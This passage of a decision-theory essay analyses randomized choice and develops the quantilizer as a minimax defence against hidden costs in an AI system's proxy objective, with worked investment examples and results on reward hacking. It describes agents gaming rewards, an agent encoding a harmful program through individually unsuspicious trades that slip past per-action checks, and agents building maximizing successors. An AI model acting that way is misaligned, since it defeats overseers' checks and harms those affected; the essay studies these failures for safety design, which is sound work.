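But the source does affect what input one should expect. A designer may habitually choose the first item while other people habitually store lists in order, whereas a fresh random number has no connection with the list. Yudkowsky allows for this in one case, where he would randomize a study to avoid accidental correlations with other people's studies. His principle is therefore closer to Steinhardt's practice than it looks, since a Bayesian who suspects an unknown connection between a fixed rule and its inputs already has a reason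 to want a source of bits without that connection.

P versus BPP, a related question in complexity theory, is whether every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly, with a negligible chance of error on each input, also has a fast deterministic algorithm. Icard reports that most researchers have come to believe the answer is yes. Steinhardt considers this the right way to ask whether randomness helps, and expects any proof to rely on good imitations of random numbers rather than knowledge about the inputs. Yudkowsky takes no position on the answer.

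Two results from 2026 show that deterministic methods can match randomized ones. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers removed the random bits from a 1980s parallel algorithm for pairing up two groups. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a deterministic algorithm that finds the cheapest network connecting a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input. Previously, only a randomized algorithm was known to be that fast. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the result in November, and its main ideas came from an AI model.

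These results support Yudkowsky's view of what is possible in principle. But researchers had the randomized methods decades earlier, and the new algorithms work on every input, so the results don't show that designers should rely on a guess about which inputs are likely.

### Tossing a coin instead of remembering

Icard gives two reasons to randomize. First, a person may run out of time to think while a randomized option still looks best. This may happen to a footballer taking a penalty who has no good way to predict the goalkeeper. This reason fits the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that a better method without randomness always exists but takes more thought. The second reason depends only on limited memory, so it applies even if thinking takes no time or effort and every probability is known.

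Suppose the driver will pass 35 stop signs, each with an independent 10% chance of an officer. Wear on the car makes K stops cost 1.1^K in total, and a ticket still costs 20. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, but the driver has to keep count to follow it. A driver with no memory of earlier signs has to use the same rule at each one.

| Rule | Needs memory | Expected cost |
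|---|---|---|
| Drive through every sign | No | 70 |
| Stop at every sign | No | 28.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | No | 27.4 |
| Stop at 32 signs and drive through 3 | Yes | 27.1 |

The Bayesian argument doesn't rule out this coin, because the driver tosses it again at each sign. A single toss at the start would only average the results of always stopping and never stopping. A driver with a perfect memory could copy the repeated tosses by choosing at random among complete plans for all 35 signs, and at least one of those plans would be as good as the average or better. This driver has no memory and so can't carry out those plans.

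The benefit can be larger in learning. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, each equally likely, and a learner with only two internal states must keep guessing which. The best deterministic learner guesses 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. A learner that switches back to guessing 99% with probability about 0.03 after each heads stays right about 77% of the time.

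Zollman considers limited memory perhaps the strongest argument for randomizing, but he suspects it has the usual problem with changing plans. His example is a professor who must turn after the second of two identical barns, and on seeing one can't recall whether she has already passed the other. Turning correctly is worth 3, turning too early 0 and never turning 1. Her best plan is to turn with probability 1/4 at each barn, which is worth 9/8, compared with 1 for never turning. Under this plan, when she sees a barn, it is the second with probability 3/7, so turning for certain is worth 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which Zollman says is more than keeping to the plan is worth.

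But the comparison has to use the same beliefs for both options. If she is at the second barn, the plan is worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/2, and if she is at the first, it is worth 9/8. Weighted by her beliefs, the average is 3/7 × 3/2 + 4/7 × 9/8 = 9/7, the same as turning for certain, so she has no reason to abandon the plan at this barn if she expects to follow it at the next. Randomizing to make up for missing memory can therefore avoid the inconsistency that the worst-case chooser faces.

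### Sparing oneself regret

Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends flipping a coin by appealing to regret in the everyday sense. Someone must choose between two restaurants, one worth 10 and the other 5, and can't remember which is which. Either choice has an expected value of 7.5, minus the expected pain of having chosen wrongly. Shao argues that flipping a coin reduces this pain, because people feel less responsible for bad luck than for bad judgement. If so, flipping a coin is strictly better than choosing either restaurant directly.

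Tossing the coin can be better even when the options are not equally good. If one restaurant is the better one with probability 0.51, choosing it is worth 7.55 and tossing a fair coin is worth 7.5. Tossing the coin is then better if it reduces the expected pain of regret by more than 0.05. As with the officer who predicts the driver's method, the payoff here depends on how the agent chooses, so expected utility can allow for it.

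Shao gives psychological reasons to expect less regret but doesn't measure the difference. Shao also concedes that people who don't regret a reasonable choice don't need the coin. Other people might avoid just as much regret by letting a friend choose.

### Is nature an opponent?

A maxmin chooser can toss a coin because information is missing, without believing that an opponent can predict their choice. Suppose that the officer doesn't care what the driver does and is north 80% of the time. A driver who believed that the officer could predict any choice of route would keep tossing a coin after learning this figure, and would get home without a ticket half the time instead of 80% of the time. A maxmin chooser who knows only that the probability of the officer being north lies between 0.2 and 0.8 also tosses a coin, but goes south on learning that it is 0.8.

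In *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, Stucchio argues against Steinhardt that learning against an adversary belongs to game theory, because the problem is how to defeat an omniscient opponent. The worst case does come from such an opponent, but Hedge's bound holds for every sequence, including those that nobody designed.

The bound's value depends on how likely the bad sequences are. As *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) points out, a short program can produce the worst sequence by running the prediction methods and choosing whatever answer worsens their performance. Without an opponent, the driver would get 10,000 tickets in a row only if something in the world tracked the driver's rule, which is hardly worth worrying about. But an already sorted list is a worst-case input for a careless version of quicksort, and it can occur without anyone intending it.

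Guarding against the worst case also has a drawback if the learner stops looking for patterns. Suppose the officer alternates between the routes. Over 10,000 trips, a driver who noticed the pattern would get almost no tickets, while one who always took the same route would get 5,000. Hedge, choosing between the two routes, would also get about 5,000. *Best-case lower bounds in online learning* shows that a common version of Hedge can never beat the best fixed option by much more than its worst-case regret.

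The remedy is to add a third option, taking the route that the officer watched the day before. This raises the bound on regret from 59 to 74 but reduces the expected number of tickets in the alternating case to at most about 75. The driver can therefore use what they know about the officer and still protect themselves against being wrong. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) takes a similar approach to prediction in general, in which forecasters state their objective and what they consider predictable, and can then derive a strategy that provably does well by that standard.

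If the worst-case chooser really believed in an all-knowing opponent, it would be arbitrary to assume that this opponent can't see the coin. A cautious person who has no opponent can easily defend the assumption. The driver may not know what determines where the officer waits, but has good reason to think that it doesn't depend on a coin that hasn't been tossed yet.

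## An AI system that chooses actions with hidden costs: the quantilizer as a minimax strategy

The designer of an AI system can face an uncertainty much like the driver's. The system ranks its possible actions by a stated objective, the *proxy utility*, which rates some of them too highly, and the designer doesn't know which. Even without an adversary, a system that searches for the highest score tends to find actions whose scores are wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed a remedy called the *quantilizer*, which picks at random among high-scoring actions.

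MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on an online forum used by alignment researchers, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The quantilizer is relevant here mainly because its random choice solves a worst-case problem.

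### How a search finds the errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. A language model can give any of three answers to a question. A scoring system rates each answer, but superficial features partly mislead it.

| Answer | Probability before any optimization | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
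| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, but a system that maximizes it always gives the third answer, whose quality is 0.4, compared with the original model's average of 0.74. Sampling from the top half of the original model's answers, ranked by score, would give the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88. Sampling from the top 2% would give only the third answer, so the benefit depends on how far the system narrows its choice.

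*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general result. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an astronomical number of bits of information about the true objective. If the agent has to stay close to a reference distribution, far less information can still be useful, because for any number of bits there is a proxy that lets the agent improve on the present level of performance.

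*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares random choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe. Someone who searches for the reddest apple has no such protection, because the rotten one may be the reddest.

### The quantilizer and its adversary

Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the *base distribution*, which might describe how often people would take each action in the same situation. Let U(a) be the action's proxy utility and c(a) its *hidden cost*, so its true utility is U(a) − c(a).

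A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by proxy utility and goes down the list until it has collected a total base probability of q, counting only part of the last action if necessary. It then samples an action in proportion to the probability collected, so an action counted in full has probability B(a)/q. If q is 1, the system copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the system comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest proxy utility among those with positive base probability.

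The designer assumes only two things about the hidden costs. None of them is negative, and their average under the base distribution is at most k:

Σ B(a)c(a) ≤ k.

In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey explains the second assumption by comparing the designer to a teacher. A teacher who writes down an objective may forget to mention some ways of failing, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Without some limit of this kind, no strategy could guarantee anything.

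An imagined adversary knows the system's strategy P, which is the probability P(a) it gives each action, but doesn't know which action the random draw will select. The adversary picks whichever costs within the limit hurt the system most. Each possible list of costs is a state of nature, and the system has no probabilities for these states. This is the doctor's problem, except with infinitely many states.

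### Why the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer

Let M be the largest value of the ratio P(a)/B(a). The expected hidden cost of the strategy is

Σ P(a)c(a) = Σ [P(a)/B(a)] × B(a)c(a) ≤ M × Σ B(a)c(a) ≤ Mk.

The adversary can reach this limit by putting all the cost on one action, a, whose ratio is M. That action costs k/B(a) and every other action costs zero. The average cost under the base distribution is exactly k, and the expected cost of the strategy is P(a) × k/B(a) = Mk. So the worst expected cost of any strategy is k times its largest ratio.

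The calculation assumes that the strategy P uses only actions that have positive probability under the base distribution B. If P gives any probability to another action, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily costly without raising the average cost under B, so P's expected cost has no upper bound.

Next, hold M fixed and write q = 1/M. No action can then have a probability above B(a)/q. To collect as much proxy utility as possible within that limit, the system should give the best action its full B(a)/q, then do the same for the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the q-quantilizer. For any strategy at all, then, there is a quantilizer with at least as much proxy utility and no greater worst-case cost. Its guarantee is

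Σ P(a)U(a) − k/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems with full proofs. Part of the result holds even if the designer doesn't know k. According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer needs k only to decide how small q should be.

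### Four ways to invest

Suppose a system can invest money in one of four ways, the base probabilities describe what human investors do, and k is 1.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy utility | Highest possible hidden cost | Guarantee if chosen for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Buy a fund | 0.3 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Pick shares | 0.15 | 6 | 6.67 | −0.67 |
| Exotic scheme | 0.05 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

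The rarer an action is, the higher its hidden cost can be without raising the average much. People try the scheme only one time in twenty, so its hidden cost could be 20 even though the average is 1. The best single action is to buy the fund, which guarantees 0.67.

| Strategy | Cash | Fund | Shares | Scheme | Average proxy utility | Worst expected cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
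| Copy the base distribution (q = 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.05-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 3.2, almost five times as much as the best single action. It is a hedge because the adversary can't make all three of its investments as bad as possible at once. If the adversary uses its whole allowance on the scheme, it has none left for the fund or the shares.

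Widening the selection one action at a time shows why no other q does better. The scheme alone has a guarantee of −10. Each added action changes the guarantee to the average of the old guarantee and the new action's proxy utility, weighted by their base probabilities. Adding the shares raises it to (0.05 × −10 + 0.15 × 6)/0.2 = 2, and adding the fund raises it to (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4)/0.5 = 3.2. Adding cash, with a proxy utility of 0, would lower it to 1.6. The system should therefore keep widening the selection as long as the next action's proxy utility is higher than the current guarantee.

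The best q depends on how much hidden cost the designer fears. If k is below 0.2, the scheme alone has the best guarantee, so there is no reason to randomize. The 0.2-quantilizer is best for k between 0.2 and 0.6, and the 0.5-quantilizer for k between 0.6 and 2.6. Above 2.6, the system should copy the base distribution, but its guarantee is negative, so it should stay switched off if that option exists and has a sure payoff of 0.

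The case in which a single action is best depends on having a short list of actions. When the actions form a continuum, such as every possible amount to invest, each one usually has a base probability of zero, and choosing any of them for certain guarantees nothing. Carey notes in *when to use quantilization* that the worst cost k/q then grows without limit as q shrinks, so maximizing is worthwhile only if the proxy utility grows even faster, which would be a very strange objective. Copying the base distribution is best whenever no fairly common group of actions is much better than the average, which is often the case.

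Carey points out that a designer can't get the same protection by subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the proxy utility and taking the action with the highest total, because such a system still settles on one action. In the investment example, it can't guarantee more than 0.67, however the designer sets the penalty. If the penalty is 2 × ln(1/B(a)), the system chooses the scheme, which has the highest total, about 4.0, and the guarantee is −10.

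### The least favourable costs

The adversary also has a best strategy, which is to set the hidden costs at 0 for cash, 0.8 for the fund, 2.8 for the shares and 6.8 for the scheme. Their average under the base distribution is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 2.8 + 0.05 × 6.8 = 1,

which uses up the whole allowance. The fund, the shares and the scheme are then all worth exactly 3.2, and cash is worth 0. No strategy can get more than 3.2 against these costs, and the 0.5-quantilizer gets at least 3.2 against any costs. So 3.2 is the value of the game, and the quantilizer is a minimax strategy in the same sense as the doctor's coin.

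The same construction works for any finite list of actions. Find the level v at which

Σ B(a) × max(U(a) − v, 0) = k,

and let the costs bring every action above v down to v. The best quantilizer samples from the actions whose proxy utility is above v. An agent that believed in these costs would think that the proxy is right up to a ceiling, 3.2 in the example, and that any score above the ceiling is an illusion.

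### Would an expected-utility maximizer do better?

An expected-utility maximizer that is unsure about the hidden costs has a probability distribution over them. Only the expected cost of each action affects its choice, so four numbers are enough to describe its belief. If these expected costs are 0, 0.8, 2.8 and 6.8, it finds the fund, the shares, the scheme and every mixture of the three equally good. Expected utility theory then permits the quantilizer's choice, but it also permits taking the scheme for certain.

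Alexander Appel, one of the theorists behind infra-Bayesianism, points out in *infrafunctions and robust optimization* that usually only one option is optimal, so a capable expected-utility maximizer is under constant pressure to stop randomizing. In the investment example, the tie breaks if the agent lowers its estimate of the scheme's cost even slightly, from 6.8 to 6.7. The scheme is then worth 3.3, and the agent takes it every time, with a worst case of −10.

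With a different belief, the maximizer can expect to do much better than the quantilizer. The table compares them under several lists of costs, each with an average of 1.

| Hidden costs (cash, fund, shares, scheme) | Best action if the agent knows the costs | Its value | Value of the 0.5-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Scheme | 9 | 4.2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | Scheme | 10 | 5.2 |
| 0, 0, 6.67, 0 | Scheme | 10 | 3.2 |
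| 0, 0, 0, 20 | Shares | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0, 0.8, 2.8, 6.8 | Fund, shares or scheme | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An agent that knows the costs never does worse than the quantilizer and usually does much better, but one that is wrong about them can do far worse. If it believes that every action has a hidden cost of 1, it takes the scheme and expects 9, but it gets −10 if the costs are those in the fourth row. The quantilizer gets at least 3.2 in every row because it doesn't act on any estimate of the individual costs.

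Which agent is better therefore depends on whether the designer has evidence about individual actions. If an audit showed that the scheme's hidden cost couldn't exceed 2, the scheme would guarantee at least 8, and a worst-case chooser would take it without randomizing. The quantilizer is the right response only if the designer knows nothing more than the limit on the average.

The least favourable costs depend on the problem in a way that no reasonable belief about investments would, so treating them as the agent's belief and adding a rule for breaking ties is not a good way to keep expected utility theory. If the scheme's proxy utility rises from 10 to 20, the ceiling goes up to 4.5 and the least favourable cost of picking shares falls from 2.8 to 1.5, although nothing about the shares has changed. As with the bets on green and yellow, a prior can explain each choice separately without being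 what the agent believes.

A strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility isn't necessarily dominated, though some alignment researchers have assumed that it is. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states a precise version of their assumption and proves that it is false in general. The 0.5-quantilizer isn't dominated, because any strategy that did at least as well against every permitted list of costs would also guarantee 3.2, and the 0.5-quantilizer is the only strategy that does.

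### After the draw

So far the system has evaluated its strategy before drawing an action. One time in ten, the 0.5-quantilizer draws the scheme. If it then recalculates the worst case, the scheme is worth −10 and a new draw is worth 3.2, so it prefers to draw again. The same is true if it draws the shares (−0.67) or the fund (0.67). Like the bettor who keeps tossing the coin, the system never invests unless something binds it to the first draw.

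The second evaluation would suit an adversary who picks the costs after seeing the draw. This adversary could put the whole allowance on whichever action the system had just selected, and the quantilizer would average only

0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × (−0.67) + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.8.

Buying the fund for certain would be better against that adversary. But hidden costs are flaws in an objective the designer has already written, and the random draw does not affect them. So an adversary who moves before the draw is the better model, unless someone can see the system's choice and exploit it.

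A computer program is easier to bind than a person, because the designer can have it carry out the first action it draws. The designer must also avoid trying to improve on the draw. Suppose the system draws twice from the 0.5-quantilizer and keeps the action with the higher proxy utility. The probability of the scheme rises from 0.1 to 0.19, which is 3.8 times its base probability. The average proxy utility rises from 5.2 to 6.04, but the guarantee falls from 3.2 to 2.24.

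Binding is harder if the system can change its own program or build another system. LessWrong calls an agent *reflectively stable* in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. A *satisficer*, which accepts any option above some threshold of expected utility, isn't reflectively stable. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also build a maximizer, because a maximizer's results would be above the threshold too.

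A quantilizer has some protection against this. If people would build a maximizer in one situation out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer that samples from human behaviour does so at most once in 1,000. MIRI points out that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. The protection is weaker when q is small, because building a maximizer may be among the highest-scoring actions. A commenter on Appel's essay argues that the assumed limit on costs hides most of the difficulty. The limit is correct only if disastrous successors are already rare under the base distribution, and the quantilizer's guarantee isn't valid without it.

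Whether the agent has a reason to keep randomizing also depends on its goal. An agent that wants a high proxy utility but chooses by quantilizing has a reason to remove the randomness, since the scheme scores 10 and the quantilizer averages 5.2. An agent that wants the best worst case for the true utility has its own reason to keep randomizing, since replacing itself with a maximizer before the draw would reduce its guarantee from 3.2 to −10. Appel describes this agent as believing that its utility function is corrupted in a way it can't repair, but only slightly on average under the base distribution.

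The agent still needs a way to evaluate its options after the draw. Appel gives an update rule that, like the infra-Bayesian one, takes account of the branches that didn't occur. An agent that follows it never wants to replace its updated goal with a different one. In the investment example, if the draw selects the scheme, the agent values each option by the guarantee the whole strategy would have with that option in place of the scheme, keeping the fund and shares where the draw would have selected them.

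| Option after drawing the scheme | Worst case looking only ahead | Guarantee of the whole strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the scheme | −10 | 3.2 |
| Draw again once | 3.2 | 2.52 |
| Buy the fund | 0.67 | 2.27 |
| Hold cash | −2 | 2.2 |
| Pick shares | −0.67 | 2.13 |

On this calculation, the agent carries out the scheme. The costs that make the scheme worth −10 leave the fund and the shares at their full values of 4 and 6. The agent counts those values even though it drew neither option. Machina's reply to the problem of the repeated coin toss uses similar arithmetic and has the same drawback.

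### Repeated choices

Most AI systems make many decisions, and limiting the cost of each one may not limit their total cost. Suppose a system twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. If the system uses a 0.125-quantilizer each time, both numbers come from the top eighth of the range. The base distribution produces such a pair only once in 64 times, so if all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the system's expected cost is 64 times the base average. If the system instead quantilizes over pairs of numbers, it picks from the top eighth of pairs, which add up to at least 1.5, and its expected cost is only 8 times the base average.

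Taylor illustrated the danger with a system that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution gives each action an even chance. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade is suspicious, so a system that checks only one trade at a time could spell out a harmful program that random trades would almost never produce. Quantilizing over the whole sequence prevents this, but it gives up most of the freedom to improve individual decisions.

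Kosoy studied a case in between, in which penalties can build up over time but don't depend on elaborate patterns. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the system moves among a finite number of states and its action in each state affects the probability of which state comes next. Each state gives a known reward and an unknown penalty. A *policy* specifies the probability of each action in each situation. Kosoy assumes that the average penalty under a reference policy, such as human behaviour, is at most k. This average may give more weight to earlier times than to later ones.

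The proof for single decisions carries over almost unchanged. Let Z(s) be the share of its weighted time that the system spends in state s, and let Z₀(s) be the share under the reference policy. The worst average penalty is k times the largest ratio Z(s)/Z₀(s), so the system should maximize

Σ Z(s)R(s) − k × (largest Z(s)/Z₀(s)),

where R(s) is the reward. Kosoy calls a policy that does this *quantilal*. It can't always be described as sampling from a top fraction, because the system may not be able to divide its time among the states as it likes.

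Like ordinary optimal policies, quantilal policies can always be chosen to depend only on the current state and the time, so the system needn't remember how it reached that state. If the weight on later rewards shrinks at a constant rate, the policy needn't depend on the time either. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find such a policy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

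An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but a quantilal policy must in general be random. The investment example is such a case, with one decision and a state for each investment. An ordinary Markov decision process also has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a system that recalculates halfway through has no reason to change course. A quantilal policy may not look best once the system has moved on, because the worst list of penalties depends on the starting state.

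For example, suppose that each morning a fair coin assigns the investing system to London or New York. Hidden costs may differ between the cities, and their average over both cities, under the base distribution, is at most 0.5. In one version of the problem, the system can choose among the same four investments in either city. In the other, the New York market is closed, and the system earns nothing if the coin sends it there.

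| New York market | Best plan for London before the coin | Best choice in London if the average cost there may be up to 1 | Best choice in London if it may be up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2-quantilizer | 0.5-quantilizer | 0.2-quantilizer |
| Closed | 0.5-quantilizer | 0.5-quantilizer | 0.2-quantilizer |

When the system arrives in London, it can recalculate in two ways. It can reason that all the hidden cost might be in London, which would make the average cost there 1. Or it can apply the original limit of 0.5 again from its new starting point. The first method changes the plan if New York is open, and reduces the guarantee, as calculated before the coin toss, from 4.5 to 4.2. The second changes the plan if New York is closed, and reduces the guarantee from 1.6 to 1. Neither method preserves the guarantee in both versions, because one limit covers both cities, which makes the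 set of possible costs non-rectangular.

The best plan is bolder when both markets are open because the system earns money in both cities, while the adversary can do no more damage than before. A system that calculates its policy once and follows it gets the full guarantee in either version. A system that recalculates with Appel's rule also gets the full guarantee, but to decide how to invest in London, it has to know what it would have done in New York.

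## Training AI systems against a worst-case reward: when the guarantee holds and what tests found

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an action may be worse than its proxy utility indicates but never better. This assumption can easily be wrong, because an objective that leaves out some harms may also leave out some benefits. Carey worked out which strategies have the best guarantee under other assumptions and tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. Researchers have since tried other kinds of worst-case reward. Whether a system has any reason to randomize against these rewards depends on what the imagined adversary may do.

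### When the proxy can also underrate an action

Carey keeps the limit k on the average hidden cost, but allows some actions to have a hidden benefit, which counts as a negative cost. If no benefit can exceed b, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, which is now

Σ P(a)U(a) − (k + (1 − q)b)/q.

The guarantee falls as b rises, because the adversary can add to the cost of an action the system favours and offset this with a benefit for one it neglects, without raising the average cost. In the four-investment example, where k is 1, allowing benefits of up to 1 (b = 1) lowers the 0.5-quantilizer's guarantee from 3.2 to 2.2. Copying the base distribution guarantees 1.6 whatever b is, so it becomes the best strategy once b is above 1.6.

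Now suppose that no action can cost more than C, but benefits have no limit. Maximizing the proxy guarantees the highest proxy utility minus C, and copying guarantees the base distribution's average proxy utility minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these. To see why, take any strategy and find the action it uses least compared with the base distribution. Let λ be the ratio of the two probabilities. The adversary charges C for every other action and gives this one whatever benefit brings the average to k. The strategy is then worth at most

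λ × (guarantee of copying) + (1 − λ) × (guarantee of maximizing).

Carey's theorem as printed states that no strategy can beat either guarantee, but the proof supports only the claim that none can beat the larger one.

If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other strategy must take some action more often and another less often. The adversary can then increase the first action's harm and the second's benefit together without limit, while keeping the average the same.

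| What the hidden term may be | Best strategy for the four investments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Costs only | 0.5-quantilizer | 3.2 |
| Costs, or benefits of up to 1 | 0.5-quantilizer | 2.2 |
| Costs of up to 5, or any benefit | Take the scheme | 5 |
| Costs of up to 9, or any benefit | Copy the base distribution | 1.6 |
| Any cost or benefit | Copy the base distribution | 1.6 |

The first row is reasonable for a game whose score merely fails to penalize one trick. The last row is closer to a system that acts freely in the world and could do much more good or harm than its objective measures. Copying people is then the only safe strategy, but it rules out doing better than they do. The system still acts randomly, but only as much as people's behaviour varies.

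### Three tests from 2019

Carey's tests used tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments, with the reward changed so that a system could exploit it.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying upright and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
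| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The optimizers learned by trial and error from the proxy reward. An imitator learned from all the human demonstrations, and each quantilizer imitated only the fraction q of them with the highest proxy reward.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer on all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The q value of 0.01 is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in Carey's text, although the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. A value of 0.01 leaves about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

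These results provide little evidence about the theorems. Video Pinball was the only task that met the quantilizer's assumption, because its hidden term could only lower the reward. Yet quantilizing did best in Hopper, where the hidden term had no limit. Carey had expected the Hopper result, because the demonstrations with the most forward lean also had a higher true reward. The Hopper controllers also moved each joint by the average of their predicted movements instead of sampling one. The clear success in Hopper therefore came from selecting better demonstrations, not from acting at random.

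### One allowance for all actions, or one for each

In Carey's first case, randomizing helps because the adversary has one limit shared across all the actions. If each action instead has its own independent limit, the adversary can reduce every action to its worst value w(a) at once. A strategy is then worth Σ P(a)w(a) in the worst case. This is an average of the worst values, so randomizing can't do better than always choosing the action with the highest w(a).

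Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a very small example in which it matters that the limit on the adversary applies to both actions together. A system repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the adversary decides at the start which one has a reward of 1 and which has a reward of 0. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, while flipping a fair coin for each choice guarantees an average of 1/2. If the adversary could set each reward separately, it would set both to 0, and randomizing would not help.

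The same distinction applies when the uncertainty is about what an action leads to. Engineers call a set of possibilities *(s,a)-rectangular* if those for each state and action can be combined freely. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that problems with such sets always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but that without this condition every optimal policy may have to randomize and remember past events. Randomizing can help even when the uncertainty is shared only among the actions within each state, a result that *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits to Wiesemann and colleagues.

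Seeing the rewards can make most of the coin tosses unnecessary. In Grand-Clément's example, if each round counts for 10% less than the one before, tossing a coin every round guarantees an expected total of 5. A system that sees its rewards can toss once, then keep the action if the reward was 1 and switch if it was 0, which guarantees an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. This works only because the adversary must choose between two lists of rewards. If it can also set both rewards at 1/2, seeing the first reward doesn't help the system choose, and no method guarantees more than 5.

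### Penalties that act like an adversary

Many AI developers train random policies, without any adversary in mind, by penalizing a system for moving away from a reference distribution. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that the best policy under such a penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) worked out which rewards the adversary may choose.

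The most common penalty is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a penalty of strength τ, the system maximizes

Σ P(a)U(a) − τ Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/B(a)).

This is equivalent to playing against an adversary who can choose any costs c(a) for which

Σ B(a)e^(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The limit applies to a sum over actions, so all the actions in a state share one limit, and the adversary can lower some rewards further by raising others. The system's best response is to choose each action with probability proportional to B(a)e^(U(a)/τ).

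For the four investments and τ = 5, the system chooses cash 25% of the time, the fund 33%, the shares 24% and the scheme 18%. The adversary lowers the value of the scheme by 6.45, the shares by 2.45 and the fund by 0.45, and raises the value of cash by 3.55. Every investment is then worth 3.55, so the system is indifferent between them, as it was under the quantilizer's least favourable costs. If τ is close to zero, the adversary can do little damage and the system chooses the scheme almost every time.

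A penalty protects against its own adversary but may protect poorly against another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the squared differences between P(a)/B(a) and 1. Under this penalty, that ratio is zero below a threshold score and rises linearly above it. The table shows what each method guarantees against the quantilizer's adversary.

| Method | Cash | Fund | Shares | Scheme | Guarantee |
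|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Chi-squared penalty, strength 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

No strength of the KL penalty guarantees a reward above about 1.62 here, which is barely better than copying the base distribution. Training with the penalty keeps raising the probability of the scheme because the scheme has the highest score, and this adversary can use its whole allowance on the scheme.

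Brekelmans and colleagues also show that any random policy has an adversary of this kind, and that the same policy corresponds to different adversaries under different penalties. Finding such an adversary therefore justifies a policy no more than finding a prior that explains a single choice justifies that choice. The designer still needs a reason to think the errors in the reward are limited in the way the penalty implies.

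### A true reward correlated with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy, and a fixed mean and variance. The system maximizes its worst-case reward over all functions that fit these assumptions.

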